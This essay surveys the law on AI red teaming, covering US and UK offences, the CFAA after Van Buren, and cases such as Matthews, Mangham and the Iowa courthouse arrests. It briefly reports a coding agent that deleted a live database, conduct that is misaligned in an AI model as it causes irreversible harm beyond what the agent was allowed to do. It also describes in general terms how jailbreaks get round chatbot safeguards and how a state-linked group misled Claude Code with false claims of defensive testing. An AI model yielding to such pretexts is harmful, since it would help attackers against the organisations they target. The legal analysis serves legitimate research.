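# Legal defences for authorised red teaming of AI systems, and why calling oneself a red teamer is not one

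## What AI red teaming involves and where the law meets it

Red teaming means attacking a system as an enemy or a malicious user would, to find its weaknesses before somebody else exploits them. With artificial intelligence (AI), this mostly involves sending a model prompts designed to make it misbehave, for example by explaining how to build a bomb, leaking private data, drawing an abusive image or, if the model can act on a computer, doing damage there. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, breaks an exercise into four steps. A team sets its objectives, writes and enters attack prompts, works out which attacks succeeded, and acts on the findings, for instance by adding filters. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of prompts that produce the harm in question.

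The term "red teaming" comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators attack classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to do similar work. AI developers were the last to adopt the term. Few people in AI outside military or security circles knew it when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but less than a year later DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted what was then the biggest AI red-teaming exercise.

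In network security, a red teamer has permission by definition, but the AI term may cover anyone with an account. The official US definition, in the *red team* entry of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary, is a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack". *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the same meaning for the security field, but uses the AI term for outsiders who may or may not have the company's consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a red team as a group "tasked with searching for vulnerabilities, limitations, or potential for misuse", and does not mention authorisation.

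### How an AI test differs from a break-in test

In a network penetration test, a client hires people to try to break into its computers. Before the test starts, the two sides agree rules of engagement, which set the scope (the systems, methods and dates that the permission covers), the reporting duties and the legal terms. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on network red teams. None of the AI papers reported this pre-engagement stage. Some teams may have completed it without reporting it, so this is weak evidence about any particular team, but it suggests that such agreements, which are routine in network testing, are not yet routine in AI red teaming.

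The flaws are also different. A penetration tester looks for a way into a system, while an AI tester often has a valid account, types ordinary text and enters nothing that is closed to other customers. The flaw is in the model's output, which may be illegal to possess. A tester can report an unsecured customer database without opening it, but showing that a model can make an illegal image means making one. Ofcom gave a clear example in 2024. Possessing, showing, distributing or making child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is an offence in the UK, so firms could not test for it directly without risking prosecution. Parliament has since addressed this in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which creates a power to name authorised testers.

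Sinha and colleagues also point out that many well-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix, while a small change to the code often fixes an ordinary software bug. Ofcom therefore advises firms to test again after every major change to a model. Permission that covers only one fortnight and one version of the product is adequate for a network test, but it will run out quickly in AI red teaming.

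Researchers disagree about how separate the two kinds of testing should be. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a branch of network red teaming, because attackers take the easiest route through a product, whether that is through the model or the surrounding software. Others argue that AI systems are fundamentally different from other software and need their own reporting centres and bounty schemes. The first view complicates a tester's liability, because a single realistic test of a whole product can raise questions of both unauthorised access and illegal output.

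### Who does the testing

An internal tester works for the developer, as an employee or an individual contractor under its direction. An external tester works from outside, and it matters a great deal whether the developer asked for the testing.

Some external testers work under contract. According to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), Amazon used the firm ActiveFence to probe its models for hate speech, political misinformation and extremism, and Nemesys Insights to study whether the models could help someone acquire radiological or nuclear material. Large exercises combine internal and external testers. Ofcom reports that Meta's team for Llama 2 had 350 people, about 20 of them internal and the rest outside experts and contract workers. Other testers respond to open invitations. Snap worked with the bug-bounty firm HackerOne to pay hackers for each vulnerability they found, and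 gave them an initial list of about a hundred descriptions of images to try to generate.

Some researchers test AI systems uninvited. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested six popular chatbots on its own initiative. Longpre and colleagues describe an artist who investigated whether the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted work, and whose account the company repeatedly suspended without warning or explanation. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the result of red teaming can depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack it makes and what tools the model has, and a clean result does not show that the risk is low. That is a reason to want uninvited researchers as well. But only a small group of researchers, chosen by the companies, had legal authorisation to evaluate models already in public use, according to the Knight First Amendment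 Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*.

### Growing pressure to test, and little cover for testers

Governments and customers increasingly expect this work. In 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House internal and external red teaming, covering biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks and the risk that models might copy themselves; *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reproduces the wording. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, quoted in CMS's *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, goes further by requiring providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that lead to this label if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. At RSAC 2026, a security conference,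 the lawyer Scott Giordano said that red teaming "is rapidly becoming a legal standard", according to TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law*. Lawyers and security vendors stand to gain from that forecast, though the European duty gives it some support.

A duty to test does not make every method of testing lawful. In a House of Lords debate on 27 November 2025, a speaker warned that developers and public safety organisations "face significant legal jeopardy from testing" for illegal images (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Pfefferkorn (2026) made the same complaint in the United States in *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*, written after users had got Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress photographs of real women and children. She argued that the law fails to separate well-meaning testers from malicious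 users, and that this frightens companies away from rigorous testing. *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy that quotes her at length, accepts the legal point but doubts that xAI was much interested in a safer Grok to begin with. Both can be right, because legal protection removes one reason not to test but does not give an unwilling company a reason to start.

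### The legal terms

Criminal liability means the state can prosecute and punish someone, while civil liability means another person or company can sue them, usually for money or for an order to stop. The same conduct can lead to both. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against unauthorised computer access, provides for both criminal charges and private lawsuits.

A crime normally has two parts: a forbidden act, such as making a certain image or entering a certain computer, and a state of mind. The state of mind is usually intent, which is what the person meant to do. Motive is why they meant to do it. A tester who types a prompt to obtain an illegal image intends to obtain it, and their wish to fix the model afterwards is a motive. Most offences depend on intent and not motive, though motive may influence a prosecutor's decision to charge or a judge's sentence.

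The burden of proof determines who has to prove what. In common-law countries, the prosecution must prove the act and the intent beyond reasonable doubt. A statutory defence is a ground in legislation for acquitting someone who did the forbidden act, and it often shifts part of the burden to the accused. Depending on the wording of the defence, the accused may have to produce some evidence for it or prove it on the balance of probabilities. Records are therefore important for testers, and a plan written before the test is stronger evidence than an explanation given afterwards.

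Authorisation is permission that makes an act lawful, from someone with the legal power to grant it. If an offence consists of access *without* authorisation, someone who has the owner's permission commits no offence and so needs no defence. But a private company cannot authorise possession of something when possessing it is itself the offence.

A safe harbour is a promise, in a statute or from a company, that conduct within set conditions will not lead to liability or legal action. Company versions also authorise the research. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the template that the firm offers its clients, declares good-faith research "authorized" and commits the organisation that adopts it not to take legal action over that research. Good-faith research means testing done only to find and fix flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm. The commitment binds only the company that makes it. HackerOne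 issued a separate version for AI research in January 2026, which applies only to systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. IBM promises in its own policy to make its authorisation known if a third party sues over research that followed the rules. That may be useful evidence, but it is not a promise to pay for a lawyer.

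A charging policy is a prosecutor's published guidance on which cases to bring. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, CyberScoop reported. The policy refers to a "security flaw or vulnerability", and it is far from clear that a chatbot's racist answer counts as either. Longpre and colleagues had to widen the definition to include that kind of safety research.

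| Protection | Who gives it | Whom it binds | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory defence | Legislature | Criminal courts | Firmly, if the tester meets the conditions; a civil claim may survive |
| Status as an authorised tester | Public authority, under a statute | Criminal courts | Firmly, for the named tester and within scope |
| Owner's authorisation | Owner of the system | The owner, and criminal courts where the offence requires a lack of permission | Firmly within scope; no effect on other people's systems or on illegal material |
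| Company safe harbour | The company | That company | As firmly as its wording allows |
| Charging policy | Prosecuting authority | Nobody, in a way that the accused can enforce | Weakly; the authority can change it, and private claimants can ignore it |
| Accreditation (a formal finding that a tester meets set standards) | Assessor or standards body | Nobody | No immunity by itself; possibly evidence of care |

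### Three example tests

**Test A: getting a hosted chatbot to break its provider's rules.** A researcher opens an account and tries to "jailbreak" the model, that is, get round its safety restrictions, perhaps by asking it to play a character or telling it not to use the language of refusal. Longpre and colleagues found that in 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of this, and a researcher who broke them could lose the account or be sued. Because the provider wrote the rules and runs the computers, it can waive the rules and permit the access. If a company builds its chatbot on another company's model, it can authorise testing of its own service, but the tester may also need the model developer's consent.

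**Test B: checking whether an image model can produce illegal sexual images.** A developer cannot authorise anyone to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because making or possessing it is a crime against the public, not just a wrong against the developer. Only the legislature, or an authority acting under its legislation, can permit it. Running a downloaded model on one's own machine avoids the question of access but does not change the law on the image. The answer may differ for sexual images of real adults, because where an offence depends on the absence of consent, the person depicted can give it. For CSAM, Ofcom mentions an alternative from the child-safety organisation Thorn, which is to test separately whether a model can produce pornography and whether it can depict children, then infer whether it could combine them. This is a reasonable way to infer what the model can do,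 but it gives little information about whether the product's filters would catch the combination.

**Test C: running an AI agent with network access in a hacking exercise.** An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. The tester examines what it does as well as what it writes. David Patariu, an attorney on the RSAC panel, said that companies must test for harmful actions an agent could take along the way, and TechTarget cites a coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025. The developer can permit attacks on its own model and on practice machines that it owns. Only the owner of any other computer the agent reaches, or someone with the legal power to act for that owner, can authorise access to it. The tester may not know in advance whom to ask, because the agent chooses its route during the exercise.

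## Why saying "I was red teaming" does not answer a charge

An arrested tester will usually want to explain that they were looking for flaws so that somebody could fix them. Even if this is true, they may still be guilty, because motive does not matter for most offences.

### Why a good reason is not enough

In *United States of America v. Lawrence Charles Matthews* (2000), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit relied on an earlier case about a small-town mayor named Fuller. He admitted selling crack cocaine but claimed he never meant to commit a crime, because he was running his own undercover investigation into theft and drug use at a local convenience store. The court rejected this defence. The drug statute required only that he act "knowingly or intentionally", and he knew he was selling crack. His motive was to catch wrongdoers, but he still intended to sell the drug. An AI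 tester who asks a model for forbidden material, knowing what it will produce, has the same difficulty.

Permission can answer a charge, but only for things that the person giving it controls, which excludes crimes against the public. Laws against abuse images exist to protect children, and laws against spreading weapons instructions exist to protect everyone, so a company has no right of its own to waive. A manager's order to break one of these laws does not protect the employee, and the manager may also be charged.

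Anyone can also call themselves a red teamer. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on a group that it labelled GTG-1002 and believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state. By Anthropic's own account, the group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. The operators reportedly told the model that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing. An honest tester would have said much the same thing, so a police officer or judge needs other evidence to tell the two apart.

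American legislators had the same worry long before AI. In the 1980s Congress considered, but did not enact, a defence for CSAM with serious scientific, educational or artistic value, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit recounts. The Justice Department objected that offenders would hide illegal images inside respectable-looking works. A postal official testified that investigators had found clergymen, teachers, psychologists and journalists among the collectors.

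Matthews, the journalist in the Fourth Circuit case, argued that a jury could separate honest stories from dishonest ones, as courts do every day. The judges admitted that this argument had "visceral appeal", but answered that a jury can consider a defence only if the law recognises it. This seems right as a statement of how courts work, but it does not show that legislatures are wise to withhold the defence. Because false claims are easy to make, the law has good reason to demand proof from a tester, but much weaker reason to refuse to look at that proof.

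### When purpose matters to the offence

The wording of each offence determines how much a tester's purpose matters. For some offences, the prosecution must prove a bad purpose. For others, the accused can offer a good purpose as a defence. For a few, including most production of CSAM, purpose makes no difference to guilt.

**Weapons instructions in the United States.** Section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code covers information on making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), a person commits the offence by teaching, demonstrating or distributing such information intending that someone use it to commit a federal crime of violence, or by giving it to someone they know is planning such a crime. The prosecution must prove the intent or the knowledge.

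Someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb, and sends the transcript to the developer's safety team, has distributed the information but has neither of the mental states that section 842(p) requires. They do not need a special defence for red teamers, because the prosecution cannot prove its case. Their position is weaker if they post the transcript in a forum where they know that a particular reader is planning an attack. According to an abridged edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online*, prosecutors could also use the laws on conspiracy and on aiding and abetting. Other laws, such as those on exports and nuclear secrets, have their own tests, so a tester who is safe under section 842(p) may not be safe under them.

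In Britain, section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to somebody committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 it has also been an offence to view such information over the internet. The prosecution does not have to show that the accused had a terrorist purpose. If a chatbot gives a tester usable instructions for an attack, the tester may have done the prohibited act by reading the answer on screen, and may do it again by saving a copy for the test report.

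The tester then has to rely on the defence of reasonable excuse. The *Terrorism Act 2000* gives an open-ended list of examples, including work as a journalist and academic research. A university researcher who tests chatbots can therefore point to a named example, but a company's red teamer has to persuade the court that safety testing is also a reasonable excuse. That is a good argument because the work resembles research in its aims and methods, though a court must still accept it. Another listed example covers people who had no reason to believe that a document contained such information, which will not help a tester who asked for it.

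Subsection 3 requires the accused "to prove" the excuse, but under section 118 of the same Act they only have to produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must then disprove the excuse beyond reasonable doubt. Someone who relies on this defence may still be arrested, have their devices seized and wait a long time before anybody decides whether the excuse was reasonable.

The Protection of Children Act 1978, which applies in England and Wales, gives a defence of "legitimate reason" to people who distribute or show indecent images of children, or who possess them with a view to doing so (wording reproduced in Crimeline, 2018). The defence does not cover people who make the images. An AI tester might therefore have a legitimate reason to show an image to a colleague but no defence for creating it.

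In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions; Goodland v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), Lord Justice Simon Brown called making indecent photographs of children "an offence to which no defence whatever is available". Parliament has since added a narrow exception for images that a person needs to make to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings. A developer checking its own product before release could rely on that exception only by stretching its wording, and Parliament's later decision to create authorised testers suggests that it did not think the exception was enough. American law on producing such images has no general exception for safety testing.

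### Research and "ethical hacking" in court

Lawrence Matthews had a better claim to a good purpose than most defendants. He had worked in broadcasting for more than twenty-five years and had won a Peabody Award. In 1995 he made a three-part radio series about child pornography on the internet and told the FBI what he had found. The next year, while working freelance, he traded such images online. He said he was still investigating, and that traffickers would talk to him only if he sent them images to show he was not from the police. The FBI documented about 160 photographs he had sent or received.

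A grand jury indicted Matthews on fifteen counts. The trial judge refused to let him tell the jury that he had acted as a journalist. He then pleaded guilty to one count of sending and one of receiving, but kept his right to appeal against the ruling. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit rejected his appeal. It assumed for the purposes of the appeal that his account was true, but held that this made no difference. The statute required him to know that the images were sexually explicit and showed minors. It did not require an evil motive, and the constitutional protection of speech gave journalists no exception. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *High court won't hear appeal of journalist's conviction*, and he went to prison to serve eighteen months.

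The case is important for testers because the appeal judges assumed Matthews was telling the truth and still ruled against him. They held that a person who traded these images purely for research would be guilty too.

The ruling binds federal courts in only five states, and two federal trial courts elsewhere had earlier let defendants argue that they had the images for research, one as a psychiatrist and the other as an academic. The ruling also concerned images of real children, and the court relied heavily on the harm that circulating such images does to the child pictured. A lawyer for someone who tested an image generator could argue that a wholly synthetic image does no such harm. That argument would rest on the type of image and would not revive the claim that a good purpose excuses the use of illegal images.

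In *Atkins*, the defendant claimed to be doing academic research. English law does have a "legitimate reason" defence to the possession offence, but whether research was such a reason was purely a question of fact, according to a case note by LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors. An academic title is therefore not enough, and the court has to decide whether the person really was doing research that required the material. The judges also quashed a conviction for images that the defendant's browser had stored in a hidden cache, because he could not possess something he did not know existed. The same reasoning limited the offence of making to deliberate copying. This helps a tester whose model unexpectedly produces an illegal image in answer to an innocent prompt, at least until they notice it and decide to keep it, but not someone who set out to produce one.

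Glen Mangham's case shows how a judge tests a claim of good intentions. In spring 2011, Mangham broke into Facebook's internal systems, used an employee's electronic identity to get further in, and copied part of the company's source code to a hard drive. He told a probation officer that he had only wanted to find a weakness and report it. His history gave this some support, since he had earlier found flaws at Yahoo and reported them fairly quickly, and Yahoo had paid him a small amount. But he never told Facebook what he had done, and the prosecution suggested at sentencing that he had begun to cover his tracks once he suspected that Facebook had identified him.

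Mangham pleaded guilty, so the court never had to decide whether ethical hacking could be a defence. His purpose mattered only to the sentence. After hearing him give evidence, the trial judge decided that he was not an ethical hacker and had come up with that justification afterwards. In *Regina v Glen Steven Mangham* (2012), the Court of Appeal accepted this finding and agreed that he had mainly wanted to prove he could beat Facebook's system. It still cut his sentence from eight months to four, mostly because he had not passed the information to anyone or made any money. It also quashed a five-year order restricting his use of computers. The Register's *Freed Facebook hack Brit vents fury at $200k cleanup claim* (2012) reported that he was then eligible for immediate release.

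Mangham's four-month sentence is not a safe guide to the punishment for a sincere mistake. SCL's *Computer Misuse* reports that an appeal court later warned against using it as a benchmark and stressed the need to deter computer crime, whether the offender acts for gain or "out of bravado".

### The Iowa courthouse arrests

Unlike Mangham, who had no permission from Facebook, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn had a signed contract, but they still spent a night in jail. They worked for Coalfire, a security company that the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, had hired to test its computer systems and buildings. Shortly after midnight on 11 September 2019, they entered the Dallas County Courthouse, set off an alarm and waited for the police.

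DeMercurio and Wynn (2026) write in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that six officers checked their identities and authorisation and told them they were free to go. Sheriff Chad Leonard then arrived and had them arrested. They faced charges of burglary and possession of burglary tools, which carried up to seven years in prison. They also say that the sheriff did not tell the magistrate that the state had hired them, and that the magistrate later attested she would probably have released them if she had known.

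The dispute was about who could give permission. The courthouse also contained county offices unrelated to the courts, and the sheriff was responsible for its security. Nobody had told county officials about the test. Leonard insisted that he controlled the building and that only he could authorise such work, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). But a state trooper who met the same testers at the Judicial Branch Building had verified their authorisation and let them continue.

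The contract did not settle the matter. The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019) summarises a hearing where court officials described it. The contract allowed lockpicking, but the officials said they had expected this only in areas the courts controlled. It also required the Judicial Branch to approve tests outside 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., and the officials knew of no request for approval. DeMercurio and Wynn, however, say the client had specifically asked them to focus on covert entry after hours. No lawyer for the Judicial Branch had reviewed the contract, which Coalfire had based on a 2015 document. The courts had told Coalfire in 2015 that they did not control the courthouses, but they may not have repeated this in 2019.

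The Associated Press (2019) reported that an outside law firm investigated for the state courts and found no deception or ill intent on either side. The firm called the contract language ambiguous. It thought the courts could manage security in their own areas of a county courthouse, but that their authority over the rest of the building was unclear. The testers had therefore relied on a client that may not have had the power to permit everything they did, and they had no practical way to settle that question with a sheriff in the middle of the night.

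Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass in October 2019 and dropped them on 30 January 2020. In a joint statement with Coalfire, quoted in an update to Kennedy's *A Message of Support* (2019), the county attorney said that continued prosecution would not best serve justice or public protection, but he did not say that the test had been lawful.

DeMercurio and Wynn then sued the county and the sheriff. The case ended on 21 January 2026, when the defendants agreed to pay them $600,000 to drop it, according to their lawyer (Diaz, 2026, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*). The two men say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised. A settlement is not a ruling, however, so the next tester cannot cite it as a decision on who may authorise a test of a shared building. The sum is large for a county that thought it had acted properly, but defendants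 settle for many reasons. Diaz adds that the Judicial Branch, which had ordered the work, tried to distance itself from the men after the arrests and could not be held to account in court because the legislature had given it immunity.

Control over an AI product is often split in a similar way between the seller, the model's developer and the owner of the data centre. A product manager at the seller may honestly believe that they can approve a test of the whole product. The Iowa case is a reason to ask, before the test starts, who else could call the police.

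### Other defences a tester might try

The defence of necessity covers a person who breaks the law to prevent something worse, such as someone who smashes a window to rescue a child from a fire. Courts generally require a serious and imminent danger and no lawful way of averting it, and an AI tester will struggle to show either. The danger from an unsafe model is usually general, and nobody can say who will be harmed or when. A prosecutor can also suggest lawful alternatives. In Matthews's case the trial judge listed several, including studying court records and watching trials, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *First Amendment defense not allowed in pornography prosecution*. He was considering a free speech defence, but the same alternatives would have defeated a plea of necessity. For an image model, the prosecutor could point to Thorn's indirect test, and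 a court is unlikely to accept that a crime was necessary because a direct test gives better data.

A tester who has worked with the police may try to claim **public authority**, meaning that they acted on behalf of the state. In American federal courts this normally requires a real request or permission from an official who had the power to give it. Helping the authorities on one's own initiative is not enough. Matthews had given the FBI information in 1995, but this did not make him an agent of the FBI in 1996. Fuller was a mayor, and his private drug investigation still led to a conviction. His argument was about intent, but a mayor's powers probably would not have covered selling crack anyway. A government body that asks a company to test its models for dangerous outputs should therefore put in writing which acts it is requesting and which law allows the request.

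Reliance on official advice is slightly different, because the official tells the person that the act is lawful rather than asking for it. American courts sometimes accept this as a defence, reasoning that the state should not punish someone for believing what its official said. The advice must come from an official who is responsible for the law in question and knew the relevant facts, and the person must have reasonably relied on it. In England a defendant in this position would normally have to ask the court to stop the prosecution as an abuse of process, which judges do only in exceptional cases.

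An official's silence does not count as advice that conduct is legal. On 17 September 1996 an FBI agent met Matthews to discuss his earlier information. Matthews did not mention that he was trading images, and the agent did not warn him that it was illegal. Neither the lack of a warning nor his later claim that he had not known it was a crime helped him. A private lawyer's opinion may show that a tester acted carefully, but neither that opinion nor a safety team's assurance that "legal has approved this" binds a prosecutor.

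A claim of **free speech** is strongest where the test produces only words. American law gives people wide freedom to discuss dangerous subjects, which is one reason it matters that section 842(p) requires the defendant to intend a crime or know that somebody else does. For abuse images of real children, the Fourth Circuit rejected almost all of the argument. It thought a constitutional defence might exist for a few kinds of picture that do not threaten the harms the law is meant to prevent, and the usual examples are clinical pictures in a medical textbook. English courts have reached a similar result under the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2001 the Court of Appeal held that the offence of making indecent photographs was compatible with the Convention rights to privacy and free expression because it was justified by the need to protect children, as LCCSA's *R v John Smethurst*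 (2001) records.

### What a good purpose can still do

A tester's purpose can affect the decision to prosecute, even where it is no defence. Prosecutors rarely have to charge everyone who has broken the law, and they may reasonably decide not to charge a careful researcher who reported a flaw. The US Justice Department has written part of this discretion into a policy on good-faith security research. But prosecutors can take a long time to drop a case. The Iowa testers had a contract, a client that confirmed it had hired them and considerable public support, and the county still took more than four months.

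A tester's purpose can also decide the verdict when intent is part of the offence. Under section 842(p), evidence that a tester planned to send a chatbot's bomb instructions only to its developer counts against an element of the crime. Under section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act, the same evidence supports a reasonable excuse. If an illegal image appears by accident, prompt records can help show that the tester did not ask for it.

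After a conviction, purpose can affect the sentence. In Mangham's case, the Court of Appeal listed motive among the relevant factors and treated revenge as a serious aggravating one. A good motive can reduce the sentence, but the defendant has to convince the judge of it. Matthews's purpose could have counted only at this stage. He asked for a lighter sentence because, he said, he had traded images only to research a story, and several journalists testified that his research fitted the way he had worked before. The judge was not persuaded, because Matthews could produce no notes for the article, had said nothing to the FBI agent and had behaved secretively.

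A written scope makes that proof much easier. Besides the systems, methods and dates, it should state the permitted hours, name the people involved and say what they will do with any dangerous output. The person who signs it must have the authority to do so. If the Coalfire contract had stated plainly whether the testers could enter at night, and the county had signed it, the sheriff would have had little to dispute. But if testers go outside the scope, the prosecution can use it to show that they knew the limits.

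Records made during and after the test also matter, but keeping them carries a risk. David Patariu, a lawyer on the RSAC panel that TechTarget covered, said that results matter legally, good intentions do not, and regulators will ask to see documentation. Kip Boyle, a security consultant on the same panel, warned that the other side in a lawsuit may be able to obtain these records, and that a flaw the company found and chose not to fix could become a "smoking gun". The panel advised bringing in a lawyer before testing starts, since copying one into the emails later will not make them confidential.

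An uninvited tester has nobody to approve the scope of the test in writing, but can still write a dated plan, keep a complete log, stop as soon as they have shown that a flaw exists, and report it promptly. Mangham's quick report to Yahoo and his silence towards Facebook influenced the judge's view of him more than anything he said about his intentions.

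## When testing an AI system counts as unauthorised computer access

Most offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) depend on a lack of permission, so a tester who has the right permission usually needs no legal defence. It is harder to decide what counts as permission when somebody uses a valid account to make a chatbot misbehave. Congress passed the original Act in 1984 to deal with computer trespass, and later amendments and court rulings widened it considerably. It contains no exemption for research, as *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes.

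### What the prosecution has to prove

The most important offence for testers is section 1030(a)(2) of title 18 of the US Code. A person commits it by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or by exceeding their authorised access, and so obtaining information from a "protected computer".

Several of these elements are easy to prove against someone who tests an online chatbot, as Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar explain in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024). Courts treat almost any computer connected to the internet as protected. Reading information on a screen probably counts as obtaining it, even if the tester saves nothing. Intent requires only that the person meant to gain access, whatever their motive.

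The remaining question is whether the access was authorised. Someone who reaches a private model with a stolen password has no authorisation. The researcher in test A, who opened an ordinary account and then tried to jailbreak the chatbot, can normally have committed at most the second version of the offence, which applies to someone who "exceeds authorized access". The Act defines this as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter" (Gibson Dunn, 2021).

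Many courts used to read that phrase very broadly. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a website's owner could sue a visitor who broke its terms of service, on the theory that the visitor had exceeded their permission. On that reading, much AI red teaming would have been illegal, because the leading providers' terms prohibited it.

### Gates up or gates down

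The Supreme Court rejected most of that theory in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia, looked up information in a police database to sell to a man who turned out to be part of an FBI sting. He had permission to use the database, but only for police work. The Court reversed his conviction on 3 June 2021 by six votes to three.

The majority described a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either can or cannot enter a particular part of a computer system, such as a file, folder or database. The Court expressly rejected the government's argument that an improper purpose could make entry a crime under this law when the gate is up, as Proskauer explains in *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split over CFAA “Exceeds Authorized Access” Issue* (2021). The same reasoning does not help someone who enters with good intentions when the gate is down.

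In footnote 8, the Court declined to decide whether only technical limits count as a gate or whether "limits contained in contracts or policies" can count too. Schneier, in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*, found this confusing because he thought the rest of the ruling had already answered the question. The digital rights group EFF also called the footnote odd, since most of the opinion pointed towards technical limits. It relayed law professor Orin Kerr's suggestion that the footnote may have been needed to secure a six-justice majority.

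The gap is narrower than it looks for test A. A term such as "you may not jailbreak this model" restricts what customers do with a model they are already allowed to access, much like the rule Van Buren broke. The footnote matters more when a term bars customers entirely from part of a service but no technical barrier keeps them out, as with an unfinished model that anyone can call by guessing its name.

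### Does a jailbreak pass through a gate?

A chatbot has technical restrictions, and a jailbreak gets round them. Albert and colleagues describe a usual arrangement in which the user's prompt goes through a safety filter, then the software adds hidden instructions, called the system prompt, and passes everything to the model. A second filter checks the answer. The user can type in the prompt box but cannot open the other parts. If the box is one "area" and the system prompt or the model is another, a prompt that extracts information from the second might exceed the user's access.

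*Van Buren* supports two answers, depending on which passage a court relies on. In some places the majority wrote about *entering* a forbidden area. Someone who types a prompt does not enter a new area, and Albert and colleagues compare them to a thief who speaks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret. That may break another law, but since 2021 it has rarely violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Elsewhere the majority wrote about *obtaining* information located in an off-limits area, which the thief has arguably done. On that reading, even a simple content filter might mark information as off limits. Albert and colleagues conclude that the case for liability is reasonable but not definitive.

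Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that prompt injection, his term for prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions, is unauthorised access. He compares it to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into an ordinary web form and the database carries it out. Lawyers generally accept that SQL injection is illegal. In both cases, he argues, the attacker uses carefully chosen text to make a system do something its code would normally prevent.

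The comparison with SQL injection fits some attacks better than others. SQL injection typically retrieves existing records that were protected by access controls. A jailbroken chatbot writes its bomb instructions or racist joke on the spot, so it is hard to say which off-limits file or folder the text was located in. Kilovaty thinks it makes little difference whether a system stored the information or generated it, but the wording of *Van Buren* suggests that the distinction may matter. His argument is therefore strongest for a hidden system prompt, which is stored somewhere, and weakest for the harmful content that most red teamers are looking for.

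Kerr has distinguished a "real barrier", which the law protects, from a mere "speed bump", and Kilovaty also admits that it is unclear how good an AI filter must be to count as a real barrier. One solution he suggests is to look more closely at the user's state of mind and at what they generated. But that would turn a law about access into a law about content, and other statutes already cover dangerous content, with their own limits and defences.

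Albert and colleagues suggest that a court might see a language model as just a more powerful database with no separate areas inside it, and that this would increase liability. It is hard to see why, since a customer with a valid login would then have no internal boundaries to cross.

An ordinary jailbreak from a valid account is probably not a CFAA offence. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* takes this view fairly confidently, arguing that the Act applies only when someone hacks to gain access they do not have. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* is more cautious. It repeats the advice that researchers are safe if they use credentials issued to them and access only what those credentials allow, but it describes adversarial attacks on AI as an open question.

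### What the courts have said since

The most relevant lawsuits are between business rivals. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI search service for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025. In its complaint, OpenEvidence (2025) accused Pathway of "dozens" of prompt injection attacks and called the technique "a type of cyberattack". It dropped the case in October, after Doximity bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Soon afterwards, it settled with another competitor.

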